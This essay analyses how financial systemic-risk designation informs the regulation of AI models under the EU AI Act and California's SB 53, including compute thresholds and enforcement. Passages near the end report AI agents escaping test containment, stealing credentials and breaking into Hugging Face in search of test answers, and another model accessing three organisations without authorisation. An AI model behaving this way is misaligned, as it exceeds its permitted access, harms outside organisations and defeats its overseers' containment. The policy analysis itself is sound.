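# Designating AI models for systemic risk: lessons from banks and other financial firms

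## Designation for systemic risk in finance and in AI

In financial regulation, designation is an official classification that gives a firm extra legal duties. Regulators use it to limit systemic risk, which is the risk that one firm's distress, or a shock that hits many firms at once, disrupts the financial system and harms the wider economy. Governments wrote most of the current rules after the 2008 financial crisis. Since August 2025, the European Union has applied a similar rule to artificial intelligence. Under its AI Act, some general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products) count as models "with systemic risk", and their providers take on extra duties. California also has a rule for AI developers. AI regulators are new to designation, but financial regulators have had about fifteen years to find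 out how it goes wrong. How much AI regulators can learn from that experience depends on how similar the two problems are.

### Lehman Brothers and AIG

Lehman Brothers, a large US investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The next day, the US government rescued American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold protection on financial assets without having to hold reserves against the claims. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to AIG, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, because officials feared that its collapse would set off losses at one firm after another.

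The Commission, the panel that investigated the crisis, blamed the panic partly on "a tangle of interconnections" among firms that markets thought too big to fail. Officials could not see these connections, and the Commission found that a month before Lehman's collapse the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking what exposures Lehman's derivatives contracts had created. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) recall in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that even AIG's trading partners could not see most of its exposures, and that they rushed to close their positions once trouble showed. Officials also improvised, rescuing the investment bank Bear Stearns, letting Lehman fail and then saving AIG, and this inconsistency fed the panic.

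Designation addresses part of this problem. Regulators decide in calm times which firms could do such damage, collect information from them and make them safer. Designation also addresses moral hazard, the temptation to take larger risks when someone else will bear the losses. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, set out the approach in October 2010 in *Reducing the moral hazard posed by systemically important financial institutions*. The paper defined such institutions as those whose "disorderly failure" would significantly disrupt the financial system and the economy, because of their size, complexity and interconnectedness. But the Inquiry Commission said that regulators before 2008 already had ample powers in many areas and chose not to use them, so designation could not be a complete remedy.

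### The six parts of a designation rule

Any designation rule has to settle six things: which indicator to use, where to set the threshold, how much room to leave for judgement, what duties follow, how a designation can be removed, and how courts can review it. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, lets a council of US financial regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), designate financial companies other than banks. The section covers all six in a few pages of the U.S. Code.

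The indicator is whatever the regulator looks at. Section 113 lists ten specific indicators, including a company's leverage (how much it has borrowed relative to its own funds), its dealings with other large financial firms and its reliance on short-term funding. Financial rules of this kind often consider interconnectedness, meaning the links through which trouble at one firm reaches others, and substitutability, meaning how easily customers could replace what a firm provides if it stopped.

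A threshold sets the level at which an indicator has legal consequences. It can be absolute, such as 50 billion dollars of assets, or relative, such as a share of the market. Section 113 has no numerical threshold. Its test is whether the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States", so a company can't be sure where it stands and much depends on judgement. The Council may consider any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate, and it decides by a two-thirds vote that must include its chairperson. The FSB defended the use of judgement, arguing that large institutions differ too much in structure and activity to be classified by indicators alone. The EU's rule for AI starts with a number but also lets the European Commission designate a model that falls below it.

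Once a US company is designated, the Federal Reserve supervises it under stricter standards than apply to its peers. The FSB's measures for the largest global institutions include more capital to absorb losses, closer supervision, and mandatory plans for recovery or orderly shutdown. For AI models, the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists model evaluations, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, reporting of serious incidents, and cybersecurity.

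The Council must re-evaluate each company at least once a year, and must rescind the designation if two-thirds of its members, including the chairperson, find that the company no longer meets the test. A company can contest a proposed designation at a hearing, and then has 30 days from notice of the final decision to sue in federal court. The court may consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which means that it reviews the quality of the Council's reasoning and does not make the decision itself.

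These parts affect one another. Heavy duties give firms a reason to reduce whatever the indicator measures. A precise threshold leaves the regulator less to explain in court than a vague one, but it goes out of date sooner.

### Training compute

The main indicator for AI models is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, caution against confusing this total with a chip's speed. They give the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second.

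A short formula gives a good estimate for many language models. Such a model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs a forward pass to produce a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition). It then runs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, at about twice that cost. Together that makes six operations per parameter per token:

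training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Doing that much computation in a week would take about 190,000 A100 chips running at their full rated speed, which no real training run achieves. The example is close to Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives that model's training budget as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With the figure of about 15 trillion tokens in *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), the formula gives a result about 4 percent lower.

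In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts the formula for some large "dense" language models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. A provider may instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Whatever the method, the estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent. An error of that size would not change the result in the worked example, since even 2.5 × 10^25 is well over the threshold. But if a provider reports 0.9 × 10^25, the true figure could be nearly 1.2 × 10^25, which is also over the threshold.

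A model's training compute also depends on its design. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which route each token through only a fraction of their parameters. Researchers estimating the compute of these models count only the active parameters, as *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, its training compute would drop to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, but its risk would not necessarily fall by the same proportion.

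Opinions also differ on which operations to include. The Commission's total includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to its compute. That argument has weakened as developers rely more on training after the main run. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists advances in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, among the developments that have already called the EU's compute test into question.

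### Harm from failure and harm from operation

Regulators designate a bank because its failure would hurt others. They therefore require it to hold capital, which makes failure less likely, and to plan for an orderly shutdown, which makes failure less destructive. Failure would hurt the bank first, so its owners have at least some reason to prevent it, though the 2008 financial crisis showed that this incentive is not enough.

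An AI model can do harm while working properly, for example by giving an attacker correct instructions. The EU's code of practice for providers lists four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on legal responsibility for harm from advanced AI, attributes systemic risk under the AI Act to a model's underlying capabilities, which could have wide effects before anyone deploys the model for a particular purpose. Neither more capital nor a shutdown plan for the company would reduce these risks.

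Financial rules focus mainly on a firm's failure and the EU's rule for AI models focuses mainly on capability, but the difference is one of emphasis. Section 113 lets FSOC designate a company because of its possible distress *or* because of the nature, scale or mix of its activities, and the stated purpose of the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* covers risks from "ongoing activities" as well as from failure. AI can also cause the kind of harm that banks can. Cecchetti and colleagues describe financial firms that depend on a handful of AI suppliers, cannot easily switch, and would all suffer from the same software fault or ransomware attack.

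Much of the experience from financial regulation still applies to AI despite this difference, because it concerns numbers and procedures more than banks. Once a regulator attaches duties to a numerical threshold, whether in dollars or FLOP, somebody has to decide what counts toward it and when to measure it. The threshold will need to change as the industry grows. Regulators also need to review old designations and give reasons for new ones that will hold up in court.

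The measures used for banks are much less safe to copy for AI. A bank's failure matters less if other banks can process the same payments, but having several models that can help an attacker equally well gives the attacker more options. Size also means something different. A bank's debts are part of the harm itself, since they are what its creditors stand to lose, whereas training compute helps to produce capabilities, which may produce harm in the wrong hands. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for large-scale risk, but they defend it as a first filter because a company can estimate it before training starts and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Closer evaluation should then determine which safeguards a model needs.

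Hacker and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the EU has borrowed too little from finance. Research on financial crises examines interactions between institutions, whereas the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of single, highly advanced models. The Act can therefore miss a modest model that hundreds of applications depend on. This seems right as a criticism of the Act's definition, but it is weaker as a criticism of the threshold. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may use compute, benchmark scores or company size to limit duties for practical reasons, provided that nobody mistakes the limit for the risk. This suggests that financial indicators such as interconnectedness and substitutability suit harms from dependence on AI, and that harms from capability need separate measures.

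### Designating a firm or a model

Designation under Section 113 applies to a company, while classification under the AI Act applies to a model. A company's designation stays in place when its products change, and the duties cover its whole business. For a classified model, the European Commission holds the provider responsible for carrying out the duties. A provider with three models over the compute threshold must notify the Commission of all three, and the process starts again with each new one.

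Classifying models rather than companies is attractive because compute and capabilities belong to models, and a company can sell a powerful model alongside a dozen harmless ones. It also makes designation harder to remove. A financial company can sell assets until it no longer poses the threat that led to its designation, but a model's training compute can never go down. Its provider has to argue that the presumption of systemic risk should not apply, or wait for the regulator to raise the threshold.

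Designating individual models also leaves gaps. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that systems built purely for a laboratory's internal use fall largely outside any formal regime, although internal versions are often the most capable. Mehta proposes a category of "Systemically Important AI Institution", modelled on the designation of global banks. A laboratory would qualify through its overall capabilities, its concentration of computing power or the number of other services that rely on it, independently of any single model. This would suit duties that concern the whole organisation, such as guarding against theft or insider sabotage. However, someone would have to combine those three criteria into a measure of a whole company, and Mehta offers no tested way of doing so. A rule that combines model and company criteria is easier to write. California's law identifies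 models by the compute used and uses the developer's revenue to identify companies that can bear the heavier duties.

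## The EU rule for AI models with systemic risk

Most of the EU's rule on systemic risk is in three articles of the AI Act. Article 51 determines which models the rule covers, Article 52 sets the procedure, and Article 55 lists the duties. The European Commission enforces the rule through its AI Office. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

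### Which models the rule covers

The rule on systemic risk applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model can meet the test without being general-purpose, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the test but isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather is outside the rule however much compute was used to train it.

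Article 51(1) gives two routes to classification. The first depends on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Benchmarks and other technical tools are supposed to establish whether a model has them, but under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that the Commission can change.

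Under the other route, the Commission decides that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models on the first route, based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Act uses the word "designation" only for these decisions. Under the first route, a model acquires its status and its provider's duties begin without any official decision.

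The first route combines an absolute threshold with a relative definition. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP stays the same until the Commission amends it, but the set of "most advanced models" changes whenever a laboratory releases a better one. The Commission accepts this and expects the level of high-impact capabilities to rise over time. As training runs grow, more models will exceed the threshold without being among the most advanced. Their providers can try to rebut the presumption, but must supply the evidence.

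### The separate definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three elements. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the companies and products that build on a model.

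Article 51(1) reads as if a model with high-impact capabilities automatically presents systemic risk, since either route is enough for classification. Hacker and colleagues argue that such capabilities are necessary, but that a model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise the law would treat every leading model as a systemic risk, including one whose near-perfect guardrails prevented it from causing that kind of harm.

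Article 52 gives this reading some support. It allows a provider to argue that a model over the threshold "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, and the European Commission accepts that a provider might argue this even about a model with high-impact capabilities. The argument would be pointless if capabilities alone were enough to establish systemic risk. But the Commission rejects the guardrails example. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider must manage it.

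The Commission seems right about the example. If guardrails took a model outside the rule, Article 55 would no longer require its provider to maintain them, or to protect the model from thieves who could remove them. The reading of Hacker and colleagues then has little practical effect, because a provider would need a model that matches the best in the world but is harmless for some reason other than its safeguards. Such models are probably rare.

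The word "specific" matters more, because it limits which harms count. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the law supports a reading under which a risk is specific if its probability and severity together are significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would then count if new models gave attackers much more of it than old ones did. Under a narrower reading, which applied the word to broad categories such as help with cyberattacks, hardly any risk would qualify, since older models can provide some of that help too. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a wider reading, which would cover any risk from abilities that advanced models have, even if older models share them, such as writing text. That reading would include hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and large-scale discrimination.

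As a result, a harm that old and new models cause equally is not a systemic risk under the Act, however serious it is. Hacker and colleagues give the example of fake sexual images, which people have made with image models far from the frontier. They also criticise the Act's reference to the EU market because it fits harms to democracy or the environment poorly, unless courts read "market" to include the rights that EU law protects within it.

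Another objection, from Hacker and colleagues, is that older models can lose their classification when better ones appear, even though their risks and uses have not changed. This is a particular problem for new models, because when the Commission assesses a rebuttal, it considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. A model notified in 2027 might therefore avoid duties that applied to an equally capable leading model in 2025.

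### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once a model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Providers often learn this before the model meets the threshold, because they allocate computing resources before pre-training, the large initial run that builds a model's general abilities. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate total compute before that run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week period begins when the provider makes it.

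A provider whose estimate is lower has to keep counting. The Commission treats everything that a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's life, including further training after release. Suppose that a company plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP and has no need to notify. A year later it decides to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning:

8 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

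The company must now notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the extra training will take the model over the threshold, even if customers have been using the model for months. If another company modifies the model, the European Commission considers that company a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

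In its notification, a provider must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at it. With a 30 percent margin of error, the estimate is less precise than two significant figures suggest. A provider gains nothing by not notifying the Commission, because the duties start when the model meets the threshold, whether or not the Commission knows about it. The Commission can also designate an unreported model and fine the provider for failing to notify.

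Early notice gives the AI Office time to prepare, but it contains little information about risk. Before training, the provider knows how much compute it plans to use but can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

### Duties after classification

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously. They must also assess the risks from its development, sale and use, provide cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act excuses providers of open-source models from some ordinary paperwork, but all four duties apply to them if their model has systemic risk.

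The Commission also expects providers to assess risks throughout a model's life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. Most providers will look for the details in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025. The code is voluntary, but a provider that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the code covers, as Hacker and colleagues explain. Any other provider must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

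The drafters disagreed about which risks the chapter should cover. Some wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers to society, while others wanted equal attention to harms people already suffer, such as discrimination. The second approach would make providers' costs harder to predict. The code is a compromise. Its general list of risk types includes risks to fundamental rights, but the four risks it singles out, such as weapons and manipulation, mostly concern extreme dangers. A provider should still consider discrimination when it looks for other systemic risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers or the AI Office will give discrimination much attention in practice.

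Part of the chapter concerns how providers are organised. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must describe this division in its safety framework, give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

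Such rules are hard to confine to one model, because a company does not have a separate risk culture for each classified model. Although the Act classifies models, its duties therefore affect how the whole company is managed. This partly provides the organisation-wide duties that Mehta wants, but only for companies with at least one classified model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, if a company had signed the code but not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office presumed good faith and offered help. That period ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A further regulation took effect on 10 August. It governs how providers must give evaluators access to a model and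 how companies can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it imposes a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

Few people are available to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the responsible unit in July. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 people, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On either count, the team is small for a task that includes testing the most capable models in the world. The scientific panel adds 60 experts, but they serve in a personal capacity and most have jobs in academia.

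The Office nevertheless started quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office asked leading developers, whom Virkkunen did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

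Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. In July, agents built on models from OpenAI, a US developer, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), linking a possible recall to specific incidents was new.

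Constantin (2026), citing the broadcaster Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions. The main questions covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

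On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also relays the Commission's more cautious position that it has only sent requests for information under the rule and is assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet announced a penalty.

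There is even less public information about classification. Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but no list appears to be public. The Commission explains the criteria in its FAQ but names no model. Neither its page on the scientific panel, updated on 5 November, nor its account of the panel's 23 November meeting mentions a list, a designation or an accepted rebuttal.

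It is unsurprising that there are no designations, because models over the threshold need no decision. The lack of a list matters more, because outsiders have to guess from estimates of training compute which models the rule covers, and other providers cannot learn from how the Commission treats borderline cases.

### Models used only inside a company

According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the summer's break-in at Hugging Face. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, uses this finding to ask whether the Act applies to internal deployment. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Both Andrš and Apollo Research are particularly concerned about companies that use internally deployed models to develop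 further AI.

The Act may not cover models that are still being tested. Its duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, which normally means supplying it to others in the course of business. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites conclude that the Act does not cover testing, and both of the summer's incidents happened during tests.

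Several arguments suggest that the Act does cover internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to bring internal use within Article 2, which defines the Act's scope, and tests them against the exemption for scientific research and other objections. The European Commission already treats internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission also considers a model's life to begin with pre-training, and the duty to notify can arise before training ends. Neither would make much sense if the rule applied only after release.

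The strength of these replies depends on the model. If a company already sells a model in the EU, it can hardly describe later tests of that model as research before release. For a model that the company intends to sell, the Commission can rely on the duty to assess risks during development. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The hardest case is a model that the company never means to release, because the Commission would have to show that the internal use was essential to a product or affected people's rights. It is unclear whether a model that helps to build its commercial successor would qualify. The Commission's guidelines cannot settle this, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

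Stan reports that OpenAI's incident involved the company's flagship model, Sol, as well as the internal research model. This could give the Commission an easier case if the version of Sol in the test was already on the EU market. When journalists asked in September which versions were available in the EU, the Commission declined to answer, according to Cornelißen.

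## California's compute and revenue test for AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, imposes duties on companies that it identifies by the models they train. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 took effect in 2026 and mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage extreme risks. Each company applies the law's tests to itself, so no state agency has to decide which developers are covered.

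### The two tests

The first test concerns compute. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The full definition, quoted by the California Department of Technology, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains such a model, or starts to train one and intends to use that much compute.

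A company can therefore gain this status months before it finishes a model. The definition seems to exclude a company that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model, because the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much compute.

Under the second test, a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding the test by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. Using the previous year's revenues lets a company know its status on 1 January, but it also creates a delay. A developer with revenues of $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would become a large frontier developer only in 2028.

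Revenue is also an imperfect measure of resources. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors but no product to sell would stay in the lower group, however much compute it used.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the revenue test late, in July 2025, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The threshold was $100 million at first and $500 million by September. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, lists this increase among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

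### What each group must do

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees in safety roles who report serious dangers.

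Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company must explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, how it responds to such capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from its internal use of frontier models. The company must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. In its transparency reports, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send confidential summaries of risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

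On paper, California's law deals more directly with internal use than the EU's, where lawyers still argue about whether the rule applies. But California lets each company decide what goes in its framework. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 sets no particular standard for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

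The law also defines catastrophes narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of property damage. It must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The list omits large-scale manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU's code singles out.

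*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), defends this light approach as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench the wrong policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the results and gives the state some means of checking. But the state receives evidence only from companies and incidents that fall within the law's definitions.

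The penalties are small too. The Attorney General can enforce the law through civil penalties, but late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU's maximum is at least 3 percent of global turnover.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that US bills often combine a high compute threshold with one for revenue or the cost of compute. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois requires developers to have outsiders evaluate their models, while California only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. California's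 SB 53 briefly included a requirement for outside evaluation in 2025, but legislators removed it.

All three states focus on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes this as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS finds that EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than those of any of the three states. California would have benefited in July 2026 from a power like the EU's to designate smaller models directly.

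### The Hugging Face break-in

That month, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one public and one unreleased, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly background paper for legislators, reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy connecting the test environment, which was supposed to be isolated, to the internet. Once outside, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. They obtained credentials, took over outside computing resources and combined several vulnerabilities to get into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

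Between 9 and 13 July the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions and also reached accounts on several other online services. Hugging Face judged that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but that no human could have found the weaknesses in its defences so quickly.

OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the break-in triggered none of California's disclosure or enforcement rules. There are two explanations for this, and they suggest different fixes.

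The state's explanation is that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition of a critical safety incident makes this plausible. It has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
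- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died in the break-in, and no public account describes damage close to a billion dollars. Only the deception clause could apply, and escaping through a software flaw may not count as deceiving the developer. The bill's September 2025 amendments had made it more likely that a break-in like this would not qualify as an incident, because they limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

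The other explanation is the 10^26 compute threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that reliance on it had left the break-in outside the law. This is possible even if OpenAI is a large frontier developer, because the reporting duty covers only incidents that involve a developer's frontier models. The law encourages such a developer to report incidents involving its models below the threshold, but doesn't require it to. Outsiders can't easily check which models fall below the threshold, since the leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret.

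Both explanations may be correct, but lowering the compute threshold would not have been enough. Even if both of OpenAI's models had used 10^27 FLOP, the company could still have argued that the incident was not reportable. California would also need to change its definition of an incident.

OpenAI, which opposed SB 53 before it passed, has asked for changes that would address part of this problem. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. These would include conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, even if no one was hurt. That would probably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but only if the models involved counted as frontier models.

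### Anthropic's disclosure about training compute

On 4 December 2026 McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with much less. They included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, he said many recent improvements came from better algorithms as well as from more compute. He added that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

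These figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, which California's definition also counts, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The claim covers only "most" models, however, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to the post that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

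If they did, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer and must still publish a framework. But it does not have to apply that framework to its smaller models or report incidents involving them. This gap matters because some models below the threshold were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed that the rules for large developers cover models from 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research, as well as the size of training runs.

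The main objection to a lower threshold is that it would help established laboratories against new ones. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised it in October about a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic wrote. The draft treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, and Sacks thinks it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, he argued that compliance costs would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put the compute behind leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about a hundred times the proposed threshold.

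McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison. If some frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The objection about small developers depends on whether the lower compute threshold comes with a test of company size. If California lowered it only for large developers, a startup with $50 million of revenue would have no new duties, but a company that had just passed $500 million would. Sacks has a point about the latter, because it would have to build a safety team and framework from nothing, while an established laboratory already has both and can extend them to more models fairly cheaply. This seems a better argument for lighter duties just above the revenue threshold than for leaving out the most efficient laboratories' models.

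### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Another response is to regulate developers rather than individual models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a rule, a company's size or activity would trigger the duties, which would then apply to everything it develops. SB 53 takes this approach only in part, because a company has to train a frontier model before its revenue matters, and most of the resulting duties concern frontier models.

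The events of 2026 strengthen the case for a full developer-based rule, partly because such a rule would cover a company's models regardless of how efficiently it built them. Anthropic's duties, for example, would stay the same if it halved the compute used for its next model.

The summer's incidents were also partly failures of organisation. The California Assembly paper says Anthropic's models intruded into three organisations because a test environment was misconfigured. A company provides better containment for all its tests, so it would be odd to require it for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and not for one trained with 0.9 × 10^26.

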